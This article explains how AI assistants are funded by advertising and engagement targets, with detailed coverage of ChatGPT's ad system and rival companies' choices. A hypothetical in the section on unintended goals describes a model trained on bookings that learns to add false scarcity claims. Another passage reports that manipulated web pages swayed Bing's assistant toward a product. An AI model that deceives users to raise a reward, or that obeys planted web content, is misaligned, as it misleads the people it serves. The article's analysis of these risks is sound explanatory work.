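# Advertising and engagement business models for AI assistants

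## How AI assistants earn money and how they can come to work against users

An AI assistant is a conversational product that runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to reply to what people type. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI are among the best known. People use them to look things up, write, shop and ask for advice, sometimes on very private matters. Assistants are expensive to run, and some of the companies that run them have turned to advertising, recommendations that sellers pay for, and internal targets for how often people come back.

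A company might knowingly build an assistant that takes advantage of its users. It might also train a model to improve some commercial measure and unintentionally give it habits that nobody at the company wanted. Users may be unable to tell which has happened, but the remedies differ.

### Where the money comes from

Assistants can earn money in five main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, and organisations sign contracts that cover their staff. Software developers pay usage fees, which rise with the amount of text the model reads and writes for them. Advertisers pay to appear in front of users, and merchants may pay a commission, a share of the price, when someone buys through the assistant. The mix varies a good deal between companies. Business customers provide roughly 80% of revenue at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, while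 most of the consumers who use OpenAI's ChatGPT pay nothing. In December 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and 100 million paying subscribers, or about one subscriber for every twelve users, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg.

The other eleven cost money every time they ask something. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) defines inference cost as the computing and money that go into each answer from a trained model, and puts it at under a cent for a chatbot answer. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $4 billion in 2025 on answering free users, between 40% and 50% of what it spent on running its models. That is roughly five dollars for each of the 850 million or so weekly users who paid nothing, based on figures in TechSpot.

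OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13.1 billion. Running the models for paying customers cost about $4.5 billion, which would have left a margin of around two thirds. (Fortune (2025), citing a report in The Information, gave a similar figure, 70%, for October of that year.) Including the cost of computing for free users lowers the margin to about one third. These costs are falling. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, wrote in mid-2026 that OpenAI engineers had found a way to cut the cost of running existing models by more than half. But usage has kept growing faster than revenue, and Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, see this gap as what makes advertising economically attractive.

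Online advertisers mostly pay either per thousand displays of an ad, at a price called CPM (cost per mille), or per click, at a price called CPC (cost per click). At a CPM of $25, one display earns 2.5 cents. At a CPC of $3, with one viewer in a hundred clicking, one display earns an average of 3 cents. An answer costs less than a cent to produce, so with a 2.5-cent display the company makes a small profit on a free user's extra question instead of a small loss. Two hundred such displays would cover the average free user's computing costs for the year.

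A company that sells ads has a direct reason to want more visits. A company that charges a flat subscription has less reason, because its heaviest users cost the most to serve and pay the same as everyone else. It needs them to renew. An engagement target is a company goal for how much people use a product, such as a number of daily users, return visits or time spent. OpenAI long treated weekly users as its main metric. In December 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put revenue first, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. Brockman called user counts "proxy metrics" that need a second step before they turn into money. Counting visits is not harmful in itself, but the count does not distinguish people who return because the last answer was good from those who return out of compulsion.

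Advertising also does users some good. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that people with little time and too much information can benefit from a system that suggests a relevant product and summarizes the evidence for it. Ads also pay for access. OpenAI, in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), credits them with helping to keep a free version open to more than a billion people a week, many of whom would presumably not buy a subscription.

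### Three places where a commercial aim can enter

Suppose someone asks an assistant to suggest a hotel in Lisbon, and a hotel chain is willing to pay for the booking.

The company can put a labelled ad beside or beneath the answer. Separate software picks the ad, and the model writes the same text whether or not anyone buys the space. OpenAI says ChatGPT's ads work this way. Qiu and Mei surveyed the major systems in May 2026 and found ads that companies labelled and kept visibly separate from the model's text.

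The company can also put an instruction in the system prompt, a block of text that the model receives before a conversation starts. It sets the assistant's name, tone and rules, and users do not normally see it. An added sentence could tell the model to suggest the paying chain whenever travel comes up. This does not change the model itself, so deleting the sentence should also end the favouritism. Other material that the model receives with the user's question can have the same effect. Qiu and Mei mention stored memories of earlier chats, descriptions of outside services the assistant can call on, and documents fetched by a search step, where a paid bonus in the ranking would decide what the model reads. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) uses the term "probability placement" for an assistant that looks impartial while an undisclosed commercial policy raises the odds that it names a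 preferred company or ranks it first. The user sees a recommendation that reads like a judgement, with no ad.

The commercial aim can also enter during training, through a technique called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to many prompts, and a scoring rule, called the reward signal, gives each answer a number. This number might come from human raters, users' thumbs-up clicks or an automatic check. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. Nobody has to spell out what a good answer is. The procedure strengthens whatever happened to raise the score, including things the developer never thought of.

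If the training score counted hotel bookings, the model would gradually learn to favour whatever sells rooms. Undoing that would be harder than deleting a written instruction, because the company would have to retrain the model or go back to an older version. It would also have no instruction to read to find out what the model had learned.

### Exploitation by design and goals nobody chose

Firm-designed exploitation is harm to users caused by a feature or objective that a company chose, knew was harmful and could have changed.

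Cigarettes meet all three tests. In 2006 a US federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* that the leading American manufacturers had for decades controlled the nicotine in their products to create and sustain addiction, and had publicly denied doing so. The companies set the dose, their own scientists had told them what it did, and they had the means to lower it. Much of the proof came from internal documents, which is typical. Outsiders can usually see what a product does and can often work out that a company had alternatives, but they usually learn what its managers knew only through a court case or a leak. A company that fails to notice a harm may be careless without meeting the second test. If its staff report the harm and it carries on, it meets the test from then on.

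In 1998, two Stanford graduate students, Brin and Page, predicted that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over the people searching. The prediction appeared in an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which described their prototype, Google. A search for "cellular phone" on the prototype returned, near the top, a study of how phone calls distract drivers. Brin and Page observed that a search engine funded by phone companies' ads would have a hard time justifying that result to its advertisers. Google went on to build one of the largest advertising businesses in the world. Their argument does not assume bad intent, because a company that depends on advertisers has a reason to tolerate small biases in their favour. Brin and Page thought such biases were very hard for outsiders to detect.

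An unintended goal is a tendency that a model acquires in training and that its developer neither specified nor wanted. "Goal" here means a steady tendency in behaviour, and leaves open whether the model wants anything. In the Lisbon example, the company rewards its model for completed bookings, hoping that better advice will produce more of them. During training, answers that happen to include the words "only two rooms left" lead to more bookings, so the model learns to add the phrase whether or not it is true. If the company had instead put the phrase in the system prompt, knowing it to be false, this would be firm-designed exploitation, though the traveller would read the same words. The categories can also overlap, as when an employee finds the false warnings in the logs and the company decides to keep them because bookings are up.

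### Kinds and amounts of influence

Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers by what it acts on. The shallowest is the product mention, where the answer names a particular brand. The second is framing, where the answer promotes a category or a way of seeing the problem. For example, an assistant tells someone who complains of tiredness about vitamin deficiencies and says little about sleep because supplement makers have paid, even if it names no brand. The third is redirection of behaviour, which influences the user's next step. The assistant offers a link or a follow-up question, or it searches for flights on one booking site and leaves out the rival site. Every statement in such an answer can be accurate. The deepest is preference shaping, where many conversations over months gradually change what a person likes or takes for granted.

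A single answer can operate on several tiers at once, and the deeper tiers are harder both to sell and to detect. Cost per thousand impressions (CPM) and cost per click (CPC) require something distinct to count, and only the product mention provides it. For the other tiers, the paper can offer only the closest analogues.

| Tier | Payment that would fit | How an auditor could look for it |
|---|---|---|
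| Product mention | Price per thousand displays or per click | Search the answer for brand names |
| Framing | Retainer for a topic, or a fee per question | Compare answers with and without the sponsorship |
| Redirection of behaviour | Fee per completed action, or a share of revenue | Work out whether the suggestion caused the action |
| Shaping of preferences | Long brand contract, judged by surveys | Follow the same users over a long period |

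Most of the evidence for the three deeper tiers comes from demonstrations that such influence is possible. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence that any deployed product shapes preferences for commercial ends. They also include influence that no one paid the assistant's operator for. In one experiment they cite, manipulated web pages made Bing's assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a target camera, so sellers can try to influence an assistant's recommendations even if its operator refuses all advertising.

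To put a number on influence, they take the chance that the assistant recommends a product, or that the user selects it, with the commercial intervention in place, and subtract the chance without it:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences, c is the situation (including the question), and π is the intervention. "Do" means that the experimenter switches the intervention on or off while holding the rest fixed, and ∅ means off. Say a tester asks an assistant the Lisbon question 1,000 times without the sponsor's instruction, and it recommends the paying chain 200 times. With the instruction in the system prompt, it recommends the chain 500 times out of 1,000. The influence is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or 30 percentage points.

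The same subtraction also measures the effect of framing. Suppose an assistant recommends a certain treadmill maker in half of the fitness answers that turn to treadmills, and in no others. If sponsorship raises the share of fitness answers that turn to treadmills from 30% to 60%, the maker's chance of a recommendation rises from 15% to 30%. Sponsorship then has an influence of 15 percentage points, even though the assistant is no more favourable to the brand when it compares treadmills.

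A high influence figure does not establish harm. The paying chain may be the best choice in Lisbon for that traveller, in which case the instruction has improved the advice. The baseline is harder to establish, because only the company can reliably switch the intervention off, and outsiders have to approximate the unsponsored answer. Even with the intervention off, the answer may not be neutral. If the company had already trained its model on bookings, the model could favour the chain without the sponsor's instruction. Adding or removing the instruction would then change little, and the company could report an influence close to zero. Detecting this would require comparing the model with a version from before that training.

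## Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Harvard that he saw ads as a "last resort" for the company's business model. According to AdExchanger, he said he would accept them if they were the only way to give everybody in the world access to great services. On 2 December 2025 he paused all work on advertising with an internal "code red" directive, according to PPC Land. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that it would introduce ads.

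### From the announcement to 89 countries

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, set out five principles in the 16 January announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). Advertising would serve OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible. Ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled, which OpenAI calls answer independence. Advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would never sell them users' data. Users could turn off personalisation, clear the data used for ads, and always have some way to avoid ads altogether. OpenAI would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and would put trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

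The US test began on 9 February. It covered logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not those on more expensive plans. A labelled box with a sponsor's link appeared at the bottom of some answers. PPC Land gives the opening price as $60 per thousand impressions, with a minimum commitment of $200,000, which kept small businesses out.

Within six weeks the programme passed $100 million in annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year), with more than 600 advertisers, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. It then expanded to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On 5 May OpenAI let US businesses buy ads through a self-serve website, Ads Manager, and two days later it named Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea as the next markets. It added 31 European countries in August,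 according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). On 31 August OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $1 billion and tens of thousands of advertisers. By 21 October the programme had more than 100,000 advertisers. OpenAI counts 89 countries with ads, while The Information counts 83.

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that OpenAI was targeting $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If its annualized ad revenue never exceeded $1 billion before September, OpenAI had earned at most about $560 million from ads by then. To reach the 2026 target, it would have had to earn at an annual rate of nearly $6 billion over the last four months of the year.

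On 16 September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, a format that lets a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by the business. On 5 October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI made deals with two advertising technology firms in early November, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers can now use those firms' software to set budgets and place bids on ChatGPT.

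### How the system picks an ad

OpenAI described how ads work in ChatGPT in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarised the description. A parent might ask ChatGPT about hotels in Lisbon and mention a baby two messages later.

The ad system first turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists, so the system then looks for ads whose embeddings are close to the conversation's. Its index finds near matches quickly, without comparing every ad with the conversation. At this stage, the Lisbon chat might bring up ads from hotels, airlines and pushchair makers.

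A language model that OpenAI has fine-tuned for this task then interprets the chat and picks candidate ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the model as an orchestrator that infers the user's intent from several turns. It could therefore connect the baby with the hotel, which a search for the word "hotel" would not do.

Each nominated ad then goes through separate checks for eligibility, relevance and predicted engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, keep campaigns within budget, spread their spending over time and remove duplicates. An auction, not the nominating model, picks the winner and sets the price. A final check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late to display. Another model writes a neutral introduction to the placement, and ChatGPT shows the ad below its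 reply.

On its help page for advertisers, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It has not published the formula there, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score. With three hotels bidding for a click from the Lisbon parent, it might go like this:

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
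| Large chain | $3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Guesthouse | $2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Family hotel | $1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The guesthouse wins because it has the highest score. It pays the lowest bid that would have matched the runner-up's score, which is that score divided by the guesthouse's own relevance, or 0.9 / 0.5 = $1.80. It would have paid the same if it had bid $4, so it has no reason to bid anything other than what a click is worth to it. If its relevance had been 0.6, it would have paid only $1.50. A more relevant ad therefore costs less to run, and the chain cannot win simply by having the most money.

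But the family hotel loses, even though it is the most relevant of the three. When the test began in February, OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that if several advertisers competed, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. The family hotel would have won under that rule. Qiu and Mei recorded that by May OpenAI's documentation described an auction with selection "based primarily on relevance". By late October the wording on the help page was "expected relevance and outcomes".

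Outcomes here include clicks and purchases. Advertisers can now ask the system to find people likely to buy. To measure purchases, they install a pixel, which is code on their own website that reports what visitors do, or send the data from their servers. OpenAI reported in August that most campaigns bid by click or by outcome. Bidding this way probably makes ads more useful on average, because people tend to click on things they want. It could also favour a hotel that tired parents book on impulse over a better one they would need to think about.

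### What separate systems protect

OpenAI runs its ad services, ad models and ad code separately from the system that writes ChatGPT's answers. Asad Awan, its head of monetisation, has said that the model that writes the answers has no information about which ad is on the screen, according to a podcast summary by Stellar Moments. ChatGPT cannot usefully answer questions about the ad unless the user presses a button that adds it to the conversation.

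If the systems work as OpenAI describes, the guesthouse cannot pay for favorable treatment in the answer, so its influence as measured by Qiu and Mei's subtraction is zero. This is a strong protection against the simplest form of paid bias.

Outside evidence is consistent with ads not influencing ChatGPT's answers, but cannot confirm it. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, found in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that in 96.37% of placements the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This makes it unlikely that companies simply get citations in return for buying ads. But it is weak evidence about subtler effects, since an answer can favour a hotel without citing the hotel's website. The remaining 3.63% are not evidence of bias, because a large travel site may be both a natural source and an advertiser. A better test would compare answers with the whole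 advertising programme switched on and off, which only OpenAI can do.

The separation also doesn't stop ad revenue from influencing training and product decisions. OpenAI regularly updates its models and has to choose between versions. Suppose one of two versions tends to end travel answers by offering to look at places to stay. More of its users go on to discuss hotels, see hotel ads and click on them. Ads haven't influenced the answers in either version. But if OpenAI chooses that version because it brings in more ad revenue, advertising will have changed the answers that everyone gets afterwards.

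Simo wrote that OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user, which should rule out ad revenue as a reward signal. Training for helpfulness still requires a way to measure it, and her announcement does not give one. If OpenAI measured helpfulness by return visits or long conversations, the model might learn the same sales habit even if no one at the company intended it. Nothing public shows that OpenAI has rewarded the model for either ad revenue or engagement. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that users cannot inspect the training process to check whether it has biased the answers.

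The wall does not restrain the learning models within the ad system itself. If training rewarded the nominating model for clicks, it could learn that people who sound frightened about money click on loan offers. It would then target those people, even if nobody had intended it to. OpenAI's policy filters and the final suppression check are the main defences against this, so users' protection depends largely on how well these recognise someone who is vulnerable.

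Sponsored Agents separate advertising from ChatGPT's answers at a different point. The user clicks on a labelled ad and enters a separate conversation, so ChatGPT's own answers can remain independent. But the business pays for that whole conversation and has every incentive to have its agent recommend its own products. Simo had described a feature like this in January, when she wrote that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. A shopper may well find it useful to ask a hotel's agent about cots. The risk is that people will extend their trust in ChatGPT to the agent, because both reply in the same fluent way in the same app. In August OpenAI said it would explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. In advertising, "native" usually means that an ad takes the form of the material around it.

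### What OpenAI does with conversations

Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks, and never see chats. But OpenAI's software must process the conversation to match an ad to it. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and earlier responses to ads. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* points out that the conversations processed include ones about money troubles and relationships, which the system has to categorise, even if only to choose ads.

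The privacy promise therefore covers data that leaves OpenAI, but does not stop the company from using what it knows about a person to choose their ads. John Battelle, a veteran writer on the search industry, compared the arrangement in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) to leasing users' data in aggregate while targeting them personally. He also pointed out that, near the end of the February announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to add new "formats, objectives and buying models", which he considered a very large loophole.

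OpenAI has since made several of those additions. In February it described guardrails against narrow targeting. By the end of August it was offering custom audiences, which on other platforms usually let an advertiser target a list of particular people, such as past customers. The pixel also sends OpenAI information from shops about what people did after clicking.

### Time spent and the arithmetic of ad revenue

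The promise not to optimise for time spent addresses a familiar complaint about social media, where more minutes of scrolling mean more ads. For an assistant, ad revenue is roughly

revenue = users × conversations per user × ads shown per conversation × price per ad

Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reviewed more than 400,000 responses for Evertune, a marketing firm, and found ads on about 13% of them. OpenAI advises advertisers who pay by the click to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. At $3, with one click per hundred displays as before, each ad shown earns 3 cents. (The winner normally pays less than its bid, so this is on the generous side.) Assume also a billion users who each have two conversations a week, with five answers in each. A conversation then carries 0.65 ads on average, and a year's revenue is

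1 billion × 104 × 0.65 × $0.03 ≈ $2 billion

A third weekly conversation would raise that to $3 billion. The formula does not include time spent, so someone who studies one answer for half an hour earns OpenAI no more than someone who glances at it. Someone who gets a quick answer and then asks another question earns it more than either. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise about time spent and still try to bring people back more often, and it has had internal targets for daily use. Visits and time tend to rise together, so the promise does constrain OpenAI somewhat, but it would do so more if it also covered visits and messages.

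At present, though, OpenAI may not gain much from more chatting. In this example an extra conversation brings in about 2 cents, but its five answers could cost up to a cent each. Simply keeping people talking might therefore lose money, whereas a conversation about mattresses or flights pays for itself once it shows two ads. Colin Fleming, OpenAI's marketing chief for business customers, has said 20% of ChatGPT's users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. The deals with Magnite and PubMatic also imply that OpenAI had more ad space than its advertisers were filling. For now, OpenAI has more to gain from putting more ads, and higher-priced ones, into conversations people are already having.

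The October format shows ads while users wait for an image. MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* describes a small test in which several advertisers share one placement, so a single answer can carry more than one ad. Bidding for outcomes should raise ad prices, because advertisers pay more to reach likely buyers. None of these changes breaks the promise about time.

The 2030 goal of $100 billion would put OpenAI under much more pressure to increase ad revenue per user. A run rate of $1 billion from slightly more than a billion weekly users is about a dollar per user per year. With two billion users, OpenAI would need about $50 from each. The product of conversations per user, ads per conversation and price per ad would have to rise about fiftyfold.

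OpenAI also promised to put trust before revenue, and on 31 August it called protecting users' trust its "North Star". Brockman gave revenue that role in December, but he was ranking it above user counts, not above trust, so he did not openly contradict the principle. Still, staff choosing between two versions of a product now have a clear instruction about money, while the January principle does not specify how much revenue to give up for a given amount of trust.

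### Minors, sensitive topics and refusing ads

OpenAI said in January that it would not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. It also said ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics". The rule on minors is still in the October help page, which refers to age information held on the account and to age prediction "where available".

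The first test covered only logged-in users. Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’* reported that by May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who had not logged in. If a fourteen-year-old uses ChatGPT without logging in, OpenAI has no account to check. The company may have other ways to estimate age, but the rule as written depends on accounts.

For sensitive topics, the help page now refers advertisers to a separate policy and describes safeguards "designed to prevent" ads in such contexts. The NYU Stern critique raises the problem of how a system can recognise a sensitive topic among the billions of personal questions that people submit. SE Ranking, a marketing firm, found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, against 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because SE Ranking defined the category itself,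 and it could include questions that are not sensitive, such as one about buying an electric toothbrush. But the ChatGPT rate is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of "health" in that rule.

The same study found that about one ad in seven was unrelated to the topic of the prompt. The share was more than half for prompts about news and politics and for prompts about relationships. The auction may explain part of this, because when only one advertiser bids, any relevance score above the minimum wins. In the Lisbon example, the large chain would have won with a relevance score of 0.2 if the other two hotels had not bid.

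In the spring, ChatGPT also did not show ads after image generation, according to Top Growth Marketing's *How ChatGPT Ads Work*, a guide for advertisers. Since October, image generation has had its own ad format, which Simo's principles never ruled out.

People on the free plan can turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages a day, a choice many ad-funded services don't offer. The lower limit is hardest on people who depend on ChatGPT most and cannot pay. Go subscribers pay $8 a month and still see ads. OpenAI suggests that people who dislike ads upgrade to Plus or Pro.

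Income may also affect who sees ads within the ad-supported plans. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 simulated accounts to see which ads ChatGPT would show to different kinds of people. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reported that the August study found lower-income users were more likely to see ads. Such a gap can arise without OpenAI intending it, for instance if the advertisers who bid the most sell cheap consumer goods. Three of the researchers wrote about the subject again in October for the Brookings Institution, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (2026).

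### Trust figures and a resignation

On 26 March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low rates of people dismissing ads, and improving relevance. It cited these findings as grounds for expanding, and in August it said its trust measures had remained strong. It published no numbers with either statement and did not explain the metrics. Few dismissals could mean that people like the ads or that they scroll past them. In an Ipsos survey cited by The Next Web, nearly two thirds of US adults said that ads in AI search made them trust the results less. OpenAI's findings and the survey's could both be true, since people often keep using services they say they distrust, but neither the trust metrics nor the survey would detect a bias that users cannot see.

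Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the day the US test began, after two years as a researcher working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. Her essay in The New York Times, which DT Next republished, was titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). She accepts that AI is expensive to run and does not object to ads as such. But she writes that people have told ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious beliefs, in part because they thought it had no ulterior agenda. She thinks advertising built on this archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand.

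Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later versions, because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She recalled that Facebook once promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later dropped the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public.

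Ten months on, the record partly supports Hitzig. OpenAI still makes the same central promises, and no public evidence shows that an advertiser has influenced an answer. But it has gradually loosened the programme's limits by showing ads to people who have not logged in, selecting ads by expected outcomes, and allowing agents that speak for sponsors. OpenAI had announced some of these changes in advance, so they are more an expansion than a betrayal. However, Hitzig argued that erosion happens gradually, so a first year with no known advertiser influence on answers does little to weaken her argument. The programme does not so far meet the tests for firm-designed exploitation, since nobody has shown that OpenAI knew about a harm and chose to let it continue.

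Awan answers the worry about erosion by saying that OpenAI's whole business depends on trust, and that it has other sources of income, so ads will never be its only incentive. This is a fair point while ads bring in a small part of its revenue. It would be much weaker if ads brought in $100 billion, more than seven times what the company earned in 2025.

Hitzig proposed three ways to keep assistants widely available without letting the company that profits from them set the rules. Businesses that use AI for high-value work could pay a surcharge to fund free access, as American telephone companies help fund affordable rural service. OpenAI could keep its ads but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding power over which conversations it may use for targeting. Or a trust or cooperative could hold users' data on their behalf, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does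 with its members' health records. The surcharge would reduce the need for ads. As she describes them, the board and the cooperative would govern data but would have no say in which measures OpenAI uses to choose its next model.

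## What Google, Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and Anthropic chose

Google, Microsoft and Meta already had large advertising businesses that they could connect their assistants to, while OpenAI had to build one from scratch. Perplexity, a start-up that runs an AI search engine, tried ads and gave them up. Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of Claude.

| Product | Where ads appear | How the company matches ads to people |
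|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Around and inside the answer | By the question and the AI's answer |
| Google Gemini app | Nowhere yet | Planned: by clues from several messages |
| Microsoft Copilot | Below the answer | By the whole session |
| Meta AI | On Facebook, Instagram and other Meta apps | By interests that come up in chats, among other signals |
| Perplexity | Nowhere since it paused its ads | – |
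| Claude | Nowhere | – |

### Google's search answers and the Gemini app

Google puts AI-written answers in two parts of its search engine. AI Overviews are summaries that appear with the ordinary results, and AI Mode is a conversational search that lets people ask follow-up questions. Google's Gemini assistant is a separate app.

Businesses that already advertise on Google search can appear in AI Overviews without doing anything, and they cannot opt out. Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, a help page for advertisers, explains that ads from existing search and shopping campaigns enter the usual auction. To appear inside an Overview, an ad must suit both the user's question and the text the model has written. In Google's example, someone asks why their pool is green and how to clean it, and the Overview suggests removing debris or vacuuming. The ad system infers from the question and the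 answer that this person might buy something, and it shows pool vacuum cleaners.

The model's answers therefore help determine which ads Google can sell. There is no sign that Google pushes the model to mention equipment. But, as with ChatGPT's travel answers, a version that recommended more equipment would create more opportunities to show ads.

Google has gone further in AI Mode, where it launched ads in May 2025. A year later, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced a test of a format called Highlighted Answers. When AI Mode lists, say, the best language apps for a trip, an advertiser's app can appear on the list with the label "Sponsored". This is a sponsored recommendation, meaning advice inside the answer that favours a product because someone paid for it. The label has to provide most of the visible separation between ads and answers that Qiu and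 Mei found in the major systems. The format is designed so that paying raises an app's chance of being listed, which means the sponsor's influence is above zero by their measure.

The ad also includes what Google calls an "independent AI explainer", a description of the product written by its Gemini model. Even if advertisers cannot edit the text, few would keep paying for an explainer that sent readers to a rival. For another new format, shopping ads on ordinary search pages, Google tells businesses that Gemini will highlight why their product "may be the right choice" for the shopper, much as a salesperson would.

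On 28 October 2026, Google extended AI Mode ads to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Nigeria, with Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom to follow by the end of the year (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*). In the United States, it also began to show ads after follow-up questions. For example, someone who searches for a laptop and then asks for models under $1,000 might see ads with the second answer too (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). By late November, ads had appeared as late as the fourth follow-up, according to Rijo (2026, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*).

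Google says people click on sponsored products in AI Mode's lists about as often as on unpaid ones, and it considers this good news. It may well be if the ads are as useful as the unpaid suggestions, but click rates would also be similar if people could not tell the two apart.

The Gemini app had no ads in early December 2026, but Google was preparing for them. Horne (2026) reported in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, had found a job listing for an engineering director to build the ads. According to the listing, Google wants models that combine clues from several messages, recognise when someone may be looking to buy, and match that person with offers. It also wants paid content that users can clearly distinguish. After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed "Ads" in the job title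 to "Monetization" but left the description unchanged.

### Copilot's introductions and Meta's use of chats

Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot since September 2023, when the product was still called Bing Chat, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Qiu and Mei recorded that, as of May 2026, the ads appeared below the answer and the system used the whole session's conversation to pick them. Like Google, Microsoft draws the ads from existing campaigns, including automated Performance Max campaigns, in which the advertiser sets a goal and a budget and the platform decides where the ads go.

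Unlike the other assistants, Copilot adds an "ad voice" to its ads, a short text that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. A parent planning a trip to Lisbon might read that, since they are bringing a baby, they may like a hotel with cots. Users can see which part of the conversation prompted the ad, while most online ads give no such explanation. But the text also makes the ad sound more like advice, and it omits that the hotel was also chosen because it won an auction against other hotels with cots.

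Meta can earn advertising revenue from its assistant without putting ads in the chat. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's text and voice conversations with Meta AI to choose the ads and posts they see on its other products. In its announcement, Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. The company started notifying users ten weeks before the change, which applies in "most regions". More than a billion people were using Meta AI each month at the time.

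Meta promises not to show people ads based on conversations about their religious or philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, or trade union membership. The list closely follows the categories of data that European privacy law specially protects. It omits debt, divorce and loneliness, which may be more useful to someone who wants to exploit a moment of weakness. The promise covers only ads, but chats now also influence which posts and videos people see.

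Meta's announcement includes no setting that fully stops chats with Meta AI from affecting the ads and posts people see. Users can adjust their ad preferences and feed controls. If they leave WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, the tool that links a person's Meta accounts, their chats with Meta AI on WhatsApp won't affect what they see on Facebook or Instagram. Otherwise, users who object have to stop talking to Meta AI.

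Since the ads appear elsewhere, an advertiser gains nothing from a slanted answer, and Qiu and Mei found no disclosed way to pay for inclusion in answers. Meta gains from what people reveal. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that one expert expected the next step to be bots designed to keep people talking, but nothing in Meta's announcement confirms this forecast. Meta chose the policy and could reverse it, but there is no evidence that Meta knows the policy harms users, so the policy does not meet the definition of firm-designed exploitation.

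### Perplexity's withdrawal

Perplexity began selling ads in November 2024. Its main format was the sponsored follow-up question. Under each answer Perplexity suggests further questions, and a brand could pay to add one. If the user clicked it, Perplexity's model wrote the answer without the brand's involvement. This kept the answers independent in a narrow sense, but a sponsor could still gain a lot from choosing the question. A Lisbon hotel with a paddling pool could sponsor "Which Lisbon hotels have pools for small children?" and rely on an honest answer to include it. Qiu and Mei call this kind of influence behavioural redirection.

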